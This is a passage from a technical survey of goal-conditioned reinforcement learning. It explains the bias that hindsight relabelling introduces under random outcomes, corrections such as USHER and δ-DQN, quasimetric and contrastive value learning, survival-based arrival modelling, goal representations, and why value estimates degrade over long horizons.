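Relabelling can give wrong values when the outcome of an action is random. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The risky action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise traps the agent permanently. The safe action always reaches the goal in two steps. With a discount of 0.9, the value of the risky action is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and that of the safe action is 0.9² = 0.81.

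Now suppose the agent learns only from relabelled attempts. The algorithm labels each risky attempt with the place it reached, either the goal or the trap. Every risky attempt labelled with the goal is therefore a success, so the agent values the risky action at 0.9. The safe action keeps its correct value of 0.81, so the agent chooses the risky action and fails nine times out of ten. The agent also values the risky action at 0.9 for reaching the trap, which is inconsistent with the first estimate because a single action cannot lead to both places with certainty.

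HER keeps the original goal in some of the data, which weakens the bias without removing it. Suppose the agent is always sent to the goal, and each transition enters the buffer once with that goal and four times with a substitute. In ten risky attempts, the one success produces five copies labelled with the goal, and the nine failures produce one each. Successes make up 5 of these 14 copies, so the estimate is 0.9 × 5/14 ≈ 0.32. This is more than three times too high, but the agent still chooses the safe action. If the risky action worked seven times in ten, successes would make up 35 of 38 copies. The estimate would then be about 0.83, and the agent would again choose the risky action, although its true value is only 0.63.

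Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the bias to the way the algorithm picks the goal. The Bellman equation averages over next states with their true probabilities, which requires a goal chosen independently of the next state. HER picks the goal from what happened after the action. Among transitions with a given label g, the next states then have different probabilities, which follow from Bayes' rule:

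P(s′|s,a,g) = P(s′|s,a) · P(g|s′) / P(g|s,a)

Here P(g|s′) is the chance that g becomes the substitute goal if the agent lands in s′, and P(g|s,a) is the same chance before the outcome of the action is known. For a risky action that lands on the goal, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. Schroecker and Isbell illustrate the effect with an agent that has to walk around a cliff while random disturbances push it sideways. When trained with HER, the agent takes a shorter path with a greater risk of falling, because attempts that end in a fall are never counted as failures to reach the goal beyond the cliff.

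### Proofs, corrections and their costs

Blier and Ollivier proved two results about where the bias arises. In the first, they take any environment with finitely many states and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. HER always converges to too high a value for this action, from every state where the agent can still move and for every goal. In the corridor, the freeze action would reach any particular cell one time in five, so its true value is 0.18 for every goal other than the agent's current cell. Training on relabelled data alone would give it a value of 0.9, so an agent two or more cells from its goal would freeze rather than walk.

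The other result is that HER is unbiased when the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state. If an action has only one possible outcome, the label adds no information about it, so the formula above leaves the probabilities unchanged. This helps explain why HER did so well on simulated robot arms. The theorem establishes that the true values are a fixed point, meaning that the average update leaves them unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find them.

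For random environments, Blier and Ollivier proposed an alternative called δ-DQN, which splits the update in two. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′. The algorithm raises the estimate for the goal that s itself achieves, so some reward enters every update. It also draws a goal g independently of the outcome and moves the estimate for g towards the discounted value of s′, with no reward term:

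q(s,a,φ(s)) ← q(s,a,φ(s)) + η

q(s,a,g) ← q(s,a,g) + η [ γ · max over a′ of q(s′,a′,g) − q(s,a,g) ]

The increases and decreases balance on average when the estimates are correct. The q estimates are densities rather than ordinary values, but they rank the actions for any one goal correctly. A failed risky attempt can now lower the estimate for the goal it missed, because the algorithm can sample that goal whatever the outcome.

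The drawback is greater variance. Because g is independent of the attempt, most updates concern goals that have little to do with where the agent went. The network also has to represent very high values near the goal and very low ones elsewhere. In a test environment with the freeze action, δ-DQN learned successfully and HER did not. On FetchPush, a standard simulated box-pushing task, the results were reversed.

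*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps HER's substitute goals but corrects for the way HER chooses them. Its value function takes two goals, the one the agent was pursuing and the one that determines the reward, and the algorithm relabels only the second. It then multiplies each relabelled update by the inverse of the distortion, P(g|s,a)/P(g|s′). In the example, a successful risky attempt gets a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1, which brings the value back to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

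This simple weight fails when P(g|s′) is zero, as it is for the goal once the agent is in the trap. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in goals drawn at random from the whole goal space and adjust the weight to match the mixture. The agent isn't given these probabilities, so a network has to estimate them.

With this correction, a simulated car learned to wait at a red light that the HER agent ran. A mobile robot throwing a ball in occasional wind succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. In a simulated navigation task where an obstacle sometimes blocked the short route, the method succeeded close to 100% of the time and HER about 50%. On a physical robot with the route blocked, the method succeeded six times out of ten and HER four. The method matched HER on three deterministic robot-arm tasks, which did not need the correction.

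USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. The proof also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task violates this assumption, because the robot can't observe the wind, which stays fixed for a whole attempt. USHER underestimated its rewards on that task, though it still beat HER. In practice, Schramm and colleagues also limit how large or small the weights can be, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

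### Imitating relabelled attempts

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh et al., 2019) introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which trains a policy without estimating values. GCSL relabels each attempt with a state the agent reached, then trains the policy to reproduce the agent's actions as if they were an expert's demonstration of how to reach that state. The agent uses the new policy to collect more attempts, and the cycle repeats. Because the policy learns to predict recorded actions, GCSL avoids the instability of Q-learning, which trains a value function to match its own earlier estimates.

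With enough data, the imitated policy chooses action a with probability

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

where β(a|s) is the share of recorded attempts in which the agent took action a in state s, and P(g|s) is the overall chance of ending up with the label g. Suppose the agent tries the risky and safe actions 100 times each. The goal becomes the label of all 100 safe attempts and of 10 risky ones. The imitated policy therefore takes the risky action in 10 cases out of 110, or 1 in 11. Failures do count here, because an action that often fails supplies fewer attempts to imitate. But the result depends on what the agent happened to try. If 99 of every 100 attempts had been risky, the imitated policy would take the risky action about 91% of the time.

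Repeating the cycle may not lead the agent to the best policy. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) worked out how the imitated policy relates to Q-values and concluded that methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy. One way they can fail is that β in the formula pools the actions from attempts at every goal, so actions that suit one goal affect the policy for another.

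A small change to the two-action example can show this. The trap becomes a second goal, and the agent begins with the best policy for both, always taking the safe action when sent to the original goal and the risky action when sent to the trap. Each of the two goals comes up in half the attempts. Of every 100 attempts at the trap, 10 land on the original goal by accident, and the algorithm labels them as successes at reaching it. After one round of imitation, the agent takes the risky action in 1 case out of 11 when sent to the original goal, and the value of its policy for that goal drops from 0.81 to about 0.745. With further rounds, the share of risky actions rises to 1 in 9 and settles there, for a value of 0.73.

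Eysenbach and colleagues show that a simple modification does guarantee improvement, under some assumptions. In this example, imitating only successes from attempts at the same goal would be enough. Imitation then multiplies each action's probability by that action's chance of success and rescales the results, which can't lower the average chance of success. However, an agent that has never reached its assigned goal has nothing to imitate, which is the problem that relabelling was meant to solve.

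Imitating successful attempts is now also common outside goal-reaching. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists language models trained on their own reasoning when it leads to correct answers, and robots trained on attempts that an automatic detector labeled successful.

### Updating every goal at once

Relabelling with a few goals from each attempt was a compromise to save computation, since updating 512 goals from one transition takes 512 passes through a network. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid these repeated passes with a method called LEO, whose network takes only the state as input and outputs the values of all actions for all goals together. For the corridor, the input would be the agent's cell and the output would be ten numbers, one for each combination of five goals and two moves. One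 pass would then be enough to update the values for all five goals after a single move.

These updates also avoid the relabelling bias, because the choice of goals doesn't depend on what happened. A risky attempt that ends in the trap lowers the estimate for the goal, a success raises it, and the average is 0.09.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each attempt. They defined 512 goals, such as standing next to a tree, holding five pieces of wood or making a diamond pickaxe. LEO ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than relabelling each transition with every goal. Its average success rate was higher than that of PPO, a widely used on-policy method, and that of a comparable Q-learning method, with or without HER. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, PPO and Q-learning with HER both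 did better than LEO.

LEO did well on many hard goals but often fell behind on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network not receiving the current goal as an input, which forces it to spread its capacity over all the goals. Their solution, Dual LEO, adds a second network that does receive the goal. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO. The second network can also learn from LEO's successes. For example, LEO learned early on to collect a piece of coal some of the time, which gave the second network successful attempts to learn from. The second network ended up much better at the task than LEO, although a network of the same kind never learned it when trained alone.

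Dual LEO had the best average results on both versions of the game, but it still could not reach most of the 512 goals. After a billion steps, the variant that averages the two networks made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and collected a piece of coal in 57%. It reached the first dungeon level below the surface in 20% of attempts and never made an iron pickaxe. An agent that learns about every goal from each transition still needs transitions that come near the hard goals. In this comparison, the agents were only sent to goals that they had already achieved at least once by accident. Without that restriction, every method did much worse on the full game, though LEO's lead over the older methods grew.

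LEO needs a finite list of goals, short enough for the network to have a separate set of outputs for each. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where goals are continuous positions, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and replaced each target with the nearest grid point. LEO beat all the other methods in the smaller maze and roughly tied with the best in the larger one. A grid wouldn't work for goals with many dimensions, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points per dimension give 100 goals on a floor but a million in six dimensions. Unlike a UVFA, LEO also has no output for a goal outside its list.

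## Values as distances and as chances of arrival

Most of the methods described so far learn the value of each pair of state and goal from rewards, but the values also constrain one another. If cell 3 is two steps from cell 1 and cell 5 is two steps from cell 3, an agent can infer that cell 5 is at most four steps from cell 1 without making the whole trip. Some methods use these relations by treating V(s,g) as a distance. Others treat it as the probability of being at the goal at a random future moment, so learning values becomes a statistical prediction problem.

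### The value of a detour

With a reward of 1 on arrival, V(s,g) is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the arrival time. In a deterministic environment, the best value is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest route. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that learning the best values is then equivalent to learning distances, because d is the logarithm of V to the base γ. In the corridor, where γ is 0.9, a value of 0.6561 corresponds to a distance of 4.

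Where distances add, values multiply. Take any waypoint w. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for reaching w and, once there, switches to the best policy for g. If the two legs take T₁ and T₂ steps, the whole trip takes T₁ + T₂. The environment is Markov, so the second leg doesn't depend on how the agent got to w, and the average splits into a product:

E[γ^(T₁+T₂)] = E[γ^T₁] · E[γ^T₂] = V(s,w) · V(w,g)

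The best policy for g does at least as well as this detour, so

V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) · V(w,g)

For example, going from cell 2 to cell 5 through cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.590, less than the direct route's 0.729. Going through cell 3 has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because cell 3 is on the direct route. The rule holds only if the goal itself has a value of 1. If the agent got its reward on entering the goal, cells next to the goal would have a value of 1, and the product V(3,4) · V(4,5) = 1 would exceed V(3,5) = 0.9.

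Let D(s,g) = −log V(s,g). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the triangle inequality, D(s,g) ≤ D(s,w) + D(w,g). D is never negative, since no value exceeds 1, and D(g,g) = 0. These properties make D a quasimetric.

The derivation also works when outcomes are random, but D is then no longer proportional to a number of steps. The risky action from the earlier example, which works one time in ten, has a value of 0.09. Converting this value with a base of 0.9 gives a distance of about 22.9 steps, although the agent arrives either after one step or never.

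The inequality can also fail for a suboptimal policy. Suppose a corridor agent walks correctly from cell 1 to cell 3 and from cell 3 to cell 5, but pushes against the left wall forever when sent from cell 1 to cell 5. Its value for the long trip is 0, while the product of its values for the two halves is 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.656.

The inequality can also be used as an update that sets V(s,g) to the largest product V(s,w) · V(w,g) over all waypoints w. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* traces this idea to Kaelbling's 1993 work. If the corridor agent knows only the values of single steps, one round of updates gives it the correct values for cells two steps apart, and a second round does the same for cells four steps apart.

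### A one-way door

Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 lets the agent through only from left to right. Goal 4 still has a value of 0.9 from cell 3, but goal 3 now has a value of 0 from cell 4. The value also becomes 0 in the other five entries where the agent is in cell 4 or 5 and the goal is cell 1, 2 or 3.

A symmetric distance, such as the straight-line distance between two embeddings, is the same in both directions. If it correctly gives a distance of one step from cell 3 to cell 4, it also gives one step from cell 4 to cell 3.

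This error is harmless when there is no way back, since no action would help. But suppose moving right in cell 5 sends the agent down a chute to cell 1. The shortest route from cell 4 to cell 3 then takes four steps, through cells 5, 1 and 2. A symmetric distance that treats the door and the chute as ordinary two-way steps puts cell 4 one step from the goal and cell 5 two steps away. The agent therefore stays in cell 4 and pushes against the closed door forever.

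### Pulling the states apart

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, introduced a method that learns an asymmetric distance directly, without Q-learning updates. They give the agent a negative reward for every step and apply no discount, so the distance is −V. They prove that −V for the best policy is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is −V for some decision process. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore excludes many incorrect value functions while keeping every correct one.

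With a cost of 1 per step, the training problem is:

- maximise the average of d(s,g) over random states s and goals g;
- keep d(s,s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded move from s to s′.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects separate until the shortest chain is taut, so the gap between them equals that chain's length. In the corridor, the constraint limits the distance between neighbouring cells to 1, so by the triangle inequality cell 5 can be at most 4 from cell 1. Maximising raises this distance to exactly 4. The true distances reach the limit for every pair at once, so maximising the distance for one pair doesn't require reducing it for another.

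The network's encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and a fixed type of formula computes the distance from one list to another. The formula satisfies the triangle inequality whatever the encoder's parameters are. Wang and colleagues use a formula called Interval Quasimetric Embeddings, but a simpler one shows how such a distance can be asymmetric. It adds up the increases from the first list to the second and ignores the decreases. Suppose each cell has two coordinates, its number and minus its number, and the second coordinate is a further 100 lower in cells 4 and 5. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 raises only the first coordinate, by 1, so the distance is 1. Moving back raises only the second, by 101, so the distance is 101.

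In practice, the algorithm enforces the constraint on average, using a penalty that it increases while the learned distances for recorded steps are too long. It also gives less weight to distances that are already large. Otherwise, the network's parameters tend to keep growing, which slows training. A one-way door is an extreme case, because no recorded path limits the distance back from cell 4 to cell 3.

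Wang and colleagues train a model to predict the next state's embedding, and a policy to pick actions whose predicted embedding is close to the goal's. By the triangle inequality, if the predicted and actual embeddings are within δ of each other in both directions, using the prediction changes the estimated distance to any goal, however far, by at most δ.

They tested the method on MountainCar, a simulation in which gravity and momentum make many trips much easier in one direction than in the other. The data came from random actions. On a scale where 100 meant optimal behaviour, the method scored 85.6 on nine varied goals, compared with 73.3 for the same objective with a symmetric distance and 22.1 for Q-learning with relabelled goals. When the only goal was the top of the hill, the symmetric version did just as well, at about 96.

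Q-learning with a quasimetric network also scored 85.5 on the nine goals, which suggests that much of the gain there came from the network rather than the objective. But a similar combination was among the worst methods on simulated robot arms. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods must estimate the values of imperfect policies during training, and these values may not be quasimetrics.

The paper's own method assumes a deterministic environment. Its constraint applies to every recorded move, including lucky ones. If the risky action reaches the goal even once, the learned distance to the goal can be at most one step, so the agent becomes as overconfident as one trained only on relabelled attempts.

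### The chance of being at the goal

The probabilistic reading handles luck better. Suppose the agent keeps acting after it arrives, and earns a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends at the goal. Its value is

V(s,g) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = g) + γ P(s₁ = g) + γ² P(s₂ = g) + … ]

If the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, this is the probability that the agent is at g when the process stops. When states are continuous, the probability becomes a density, and Schroecker and Isbell showed that estimating this density is a way to estimate the value.

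As with any reward for time spent at the goal, the value depends on whether the agent can stay there. From cell 1 of the corridor, goal 5 keeps its value of 0.6561, while the value of goal 3 drops from 0.81 to about 0.43. For any one policy, the values of all possible goals add up to 1, because the agent is in exactly one place when the clock stops. Taken together for all states, these probabilities form the successor measure.

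### Telling real futures from random ones

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these chances by training a classifier. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws two candidate futures:

- a positive example, which is a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, after a random delay drawn so that each further step is γ times as likely as the one before;
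- a negative example, which is a future state drawn in the same way for some other random state and action.

A function f(s,a,g), called the critic, scores how well a future g fits the state and action. It is the dot product of an embedding of the state and action and an embedding of the future, much like the two-stream UVFA. Training maximises

log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻)))

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the positive and negative examples, and σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The algorithm needs no reward function and no tolerance for success.

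To see what the critic learns, fix s, a and g. The future g comes up as a positive example with probability p(g|s,a) and as a negative example with probability p(g), its overall frequency. The best classifier gives it a probability of p(g|s,a) / (p(g|s,a) + p(g)) of being positive, which corresponds to the score

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

Since p(g|s,a) is the Q-value when Q-values are interpreted as probabilities, the exponential of the score is Q divided by p(g). Suppose cell 5 makes up 20% of all sampled futures, but 40% of those that follow a move right from cell 4 and 10% of those that follow a move left. The scores are then log 2 ≈ 0.69 for moving right and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for moving left. The algorithm trains the policy to choose actions with high scores. It doesn't need to compute p(g), because dividing by p(g) doesn't change which action is best for a given goal.

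This calculation counts failures. If the agent stays wherever it lands, nine-tenths of the futures after the risky action are in the trap, and the action gets its correct value of 0.09. This works only if the trap appears in the records. If falling into it ended the attempt and left no later states to draw from, only the successes would supply futures, and the action's value would be too high. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies this kind of overestimation in contrastive learning when failure ends an episode.

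The critic's values describe the behaviour that produced the data, averaged over all the goals the agent was pursuing, rather than the best policy or the agent's current policy for goal g. For example, a skilled agent could cross a narrow bridge safely, but a random walker usually falls off. A critic trained on data from random walking will assign a higher value to a long way round. In the MountainCar experiments, Wang and colleagues found that contrastive values mostly resembled those of the random behaviour in the data, and the resulting policy scored 53.8 on the nine goals.

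Choosing the actions with the highest scores can still improve on the recorded behaviour, and an agent that collects new data can repeat the process. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, each round improves the policy, up to a small error. One assumption is that the algorithm discards any attempt whose probability would have been very different if the agent had been pursuing the state it reached. Discarding these attempts sometimes made results worse, so the main experiments skip this step, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those experiments.

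Contrastive learning was nevertheless the only method tested that taught a simulated robot arm to move an object from one bin to another without demonstrations or intermediate rewards. With camera images as input, its success rate stayed below 50%, but the other methods made no progress. A method that modelled future states explicitly did better than contrastive learning at steering a four-legged robot through a maze, where the goal was only a pair of coordinates.

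### Modelling the time of arrival

A value summarizes the distribution of arrival times in one number. In *SVL* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues estimate the whole distribution and compute the value from it. They call this survival value learning, after survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last.

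With a reward of −1 per step until arrival, the agent pays at step t only if it has not arrived by then, so its expected payment at that step is the probability P(T > t). The value is therefore

V(s,g) = −[ P(T > 0) + γ P(T > 1) + γ² P(T > 2) + … ]

For a corridor agent two steps from its goal, the first two probabilities are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives −1.9.

A network estimates the hazard, the probability that the agent arrives at step t if it has not arrived earlier. The probability that the agent has still not arrived after several steps is the product of one minus the hazard at each step. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), training on an attempt that arrives at step t raises the estimated hazard at t and lowers it at all earlier steps. If the record of an attempt stops before arrival, which statisticians call censoring, training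 lowers the estimated hazard at every recorded step and has no effect on later ones.

This way of counting makes better use of unfinished attempts. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts, two arrive at step 1, four have not arrived when their records end after step 1, and four continue. Two of the four that continue arrive at step 2. The hazards are 2/10 at step 1 and 2/4 at step 2, so the estimated chance of not having arrived after two steps is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting the four short records as failures would give 0.6, and excluding them would give about 0.33.

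Like GCSL, the method learns from recorded outcomes and so avoids the instability of Q-learning. According to the abstract of *SVL*, it matches or beats strong alternatives on offline benchmarks when combined with hierarchical policies, which break a long trip into subgoals. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues report 61% success in a very large maze that the robot sees only through images, compared with 47% for contrastive learning and 6% for the best earlier hierarchical method. However, like contrastive values, the arrival times describe the policy that collected the data.

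Modelling only the first arrival also gives the agent no reason to slow down. A simulated humanoid trained this way lunged at its target and fell over. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues solved this by counting an arrival only if the agent matches the goal for several steps in a row. According to their abstract, this version outperformed contrastive learning by a factor of two to eight on long walking tasks that require stability, and matched it on manipulation. *ChronoSRL* (2026) keeps the hazard model and adds a separate prediction of how close the agent stays to the goal over time, which restores some of the information in the occupancy reading.

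### Describing a goal by its distances

Distances can also describe a goal to the policy. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) proposes representing a goal by the list of its distances from every state. In the original corridor, goal 5 becomes (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and goal 3 becomes (2, 1, 0, 1, 2).

Park and colleagues prove that this description is sufficient, meaning that some policy given only the current state and the list of distances performs as well as the best policy given the goal itself. The list gives the value of every state the agent might enter next, so a policy with the environment's dynamics built in can compare its actions without any other information about the goal. The researchers also prove that irrelevant noise does not change the description. Two photographs of the same arrangement of objects under different lighting are the same distance from any given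 state, provided that each image identifies a single underlying state. The sufficiency theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that a network will find it or learn it faster.

Park and colleagues tested the exact description on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours. They described each board by its distances from 64 random boards, and the agent learned much faster than with the original description. In larger environments, they approximated the description with the goal's embedding from a dot-product value function.

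On 13 OGBench tasks without images, the learned embedding raised average success from 34% to 41% with GCIVL, an offline method that learns values and then imitates the recorded actions those values favour. Success rose from 35% to 60% on a task with two cubes, but fell from 47% to 31% on a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball. On two image-based puzzles, the embedding lowered GCIVL's success from 22% and 65% to zero. Park and colleagues attribute these two failures to processing the state and goal images separately.

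### A test with exact distances

The learned embeddings are only approximate. To test whether better ones produce better policies, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues gave agents exact distances in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026). They used OGBench mazes, where a standard search can compute the shortest path between any two cells. They represented each goal as a list of its distances from 64 or 256 landmarks. These are distances across the maze floor, so they don't include the time a robot needs to turn around or get its legs into position.

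The rest of the training stayed the same. The researchers compared the exact lists with the learned embeddings of Park and colleagues, using GCIVL and contrastive learning. The agent was a moving point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Agent and maze | Method | Learned | Exact | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
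| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
| Point, medium | Contrastive | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | Contrastive | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | Contrastive | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
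| Ant, large | Contrastive | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the other three, two favour the exact distances and one favours the learned embedding. Each result comes from two to eight training runs, so some intervals are too wide to rule out large effects.

Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact distances. In the large ant maze, they added it either to all distances or only to the longest quarter. With the strongest noise on the longest quarter, the lists ranked distant goals roughly in reverse order, yet success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive learning. None of the 16 noise settings differed significantly from the noise-free version. The point agent in the large maze may have been an exception. Its success with contrastive learning fell from 43% to between 15% and 32%,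 but each noisy version had only two runs.

They also replaced each list with random numbers, fixed for each cell, that contained no information about distance. With these numbers, GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time in the large ant maze, about the same as with exact distances. The agent apparently used the goal's description only to identify the goal.

Attaching the same random numbers instead to the agent's position raised success to about 71%. This method requires a map of the maze, so the researchers looked for a code that doesn't need one. They took the agent's two coordinates and added 256 sines and cosines of random combinations of them. With the learned goal embedding, GCIVL's success rose from 32% to 84% in the large ant maze and roughly doubled in the humanoid maze.

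A larger policy network had no such effect, and rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7%. Slowly varying waves worked best, which suggests that the agent benefits from a code that separates distant positions but keeps neighbouring ones similar. Sakib and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unknown.

Contrastive learning had already succeeded 82% of the time in the same maze without the new features, as the table shows, so much of GCIVL's rise to 84% came from fixing a weakness of GCIVL. The learned goal embedding also helped. With the new position features, GCIVL reached 71% when it received the raw goal and about 84% when it received the embedding.

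Exact distances can still help a network that is able to use them. The main experiments join the state and the goal's description into one input. Replacing this with cross-attention, which lets the network pick out parts of the goal's description depending on the agent's state, raised GCIVL's success rate from 30% to 63% with exact distances, but only from 32% to 36% with the learned embedding.

These results are all from offline navigation, with the robot's coordinates available as numbers. Sakib and colleagues did not test the position features on images. They report that the benefits do not extend to manipulation, where no single pair of coordinates locates the agent, or to the point agent, whose coordinates already make up half of its four-number observation. The test with exact distances did not include the cube tasks, on which Park and colleagues saw some of their largest gains.

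Online learning gives different results. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal's coordinates with the direction and distance from the current position to the goal, measured in the contrastive critic's embedding. The position is the robot's in navigation tasks and the object's in pushing tasks. The method also sends the agent to intermediate waypoints during training. It had higher average success than ordinary contrastive learning on seven of nine tasks. On the easiest pushing task, success rose from 4% with ordinary contrastive learning to 55% with the full method and 74% without the waypoints. A larger network with ordinary coordinates reached only 5%. On a ball-dribbling task, the method did worse than ordinary contrastive learning, with 13% success compared with 23%. Since the direction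 depends on both the current position and the goal, the gains could come from a better description of either one.

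## Distant goals and unseen goals

In the five-cell corridor, the goal is never more than four steps away. A simulated robot may need thousands of steps to cross a maze, and at that range it often can't use the learned values to choose a direction. An agent can also fail because its goal is new, or because it has never seen that goal pursued from its current position.

### Why distant values give little guidance

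In a corridor of several hundred cells, with a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, an agent 200 steps from the goal chooses its move by comparing the cells on either side of it. Their values are about 0.1353 and 0.1326, so it has to detect a difference of 0.0027. The table shows how often it would pick the right move if its estimates of the two values had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01.

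| Steps to the goal | Difference between the two neighbours | Right move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.012 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.0027 | 58% |
| 500 | 0.00013 | 50% |

A real network can do better than this, because its errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar and partly cancel. But the errors stay the same once training ends, so if the estimates send the agent from each of two adjacent cells to the other, it will step back and forth forever.

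Changing the discount doesn't solve the problem. A discount closer to 1 makes distant values larger, but it also reduces the relative difference between neighbouring ones. Between 200 and 201 steps, the difference in value is largest at a discount of about 0.995, where it is still only 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 at 0.99. A reward of −1 per step multiplies the differences by 100 at a discount of 0.99, but it widens the whole range of values by the same factor. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, analyses a simplified task with this reward and also finds that the useful differences can become small relative to the estimation error.

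### How errors build up

Errors in Q-learning grow with distance from the goal because the agent learns each estimate from the next one. Suppose the original corridor agent has the exact value of 1 for cell 5, and each update adds an error of 0.01. Its estimate is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for cell 4 and 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.01 = 0.829 for cell 3. By cell 1, the total error is 0.034. These equal errors leave the cells in the right order, but real errors vary from state to state and can change that order. The maximum in the Q-learning update also tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

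Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a task that works like a combination lock. The states form a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that learns each estimate from the one 64 steps later. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than the 64-step version. Both matched their training targets about equally well, but the values from ordinary Q-learning were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

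Agents showed similar limits on OGBench, where they learn from recordings of aimless behaviour, such as wandering through a maze or moving random blocks. Each task then tests them on five pairs of starting states and goals and measures how often they succeed. In the maze tasks, the agent is a moving point, an ant or a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom, and the mazes are medium, large or giant. In other tasks, the ant dribbles a ball, or a robot arm stacks cubes, handles several objects in one scene, or presses buttons to solve the Lights Out puzzle.

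Park, Frans and colleagues chose four of the hardest tasks and generated up to a billion transitions for each, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so data collection probably didn't cause the failures. Contrastive learning, which doesn't learn each estimate from the next, did much better than the Q-learning methods in the giant humanoid maze.

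The researchers also tried a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. Performance improved on some tasks, but the agent mastered none of the hard ones, and alternative architectures gave similar results. Size may matter more in online contrastive learning, where Swaminathan and colleagues cite *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) as evidence that deeper networks can substantially change what an agent learns to do.

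### Learning over several steps at once

The simplest remedy is to learn each estimate from one that lies n steps later. The algorithm adds the recorded rewards from those n steps to the discounted value of the state reached. Linking a state to a goal 1,000 steps away takes a chain of 1,000 one-step updates, but only 20 updates with n = 50. In tests by Park, Frans and colleagues, this change alone substantially improved results on many of the tasks, with the same network and training objective.

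The method assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each segment. Suppose a corridor recording starts in cell 1 and moves right, left, right and right, ending in cell 3. With n = 4 and goal 5, the target for cell 1 is 0.9⁴ × 0.81 ≈ 0.53, but the true value is 0.6561, because the target includes the two wasted moves. A larger n therefore removes some errors and adds others, and the best n differs between tasks.

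The agent can also choose several actions at a time. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) groups short sequences of actions into a fixed set of skills according to where they take the agent. The policy selects a skill, a second network carries it out, and the value function only has to compare states several steps apart. The paper reports improvements on most of the navigation and manipulation tasks tested.

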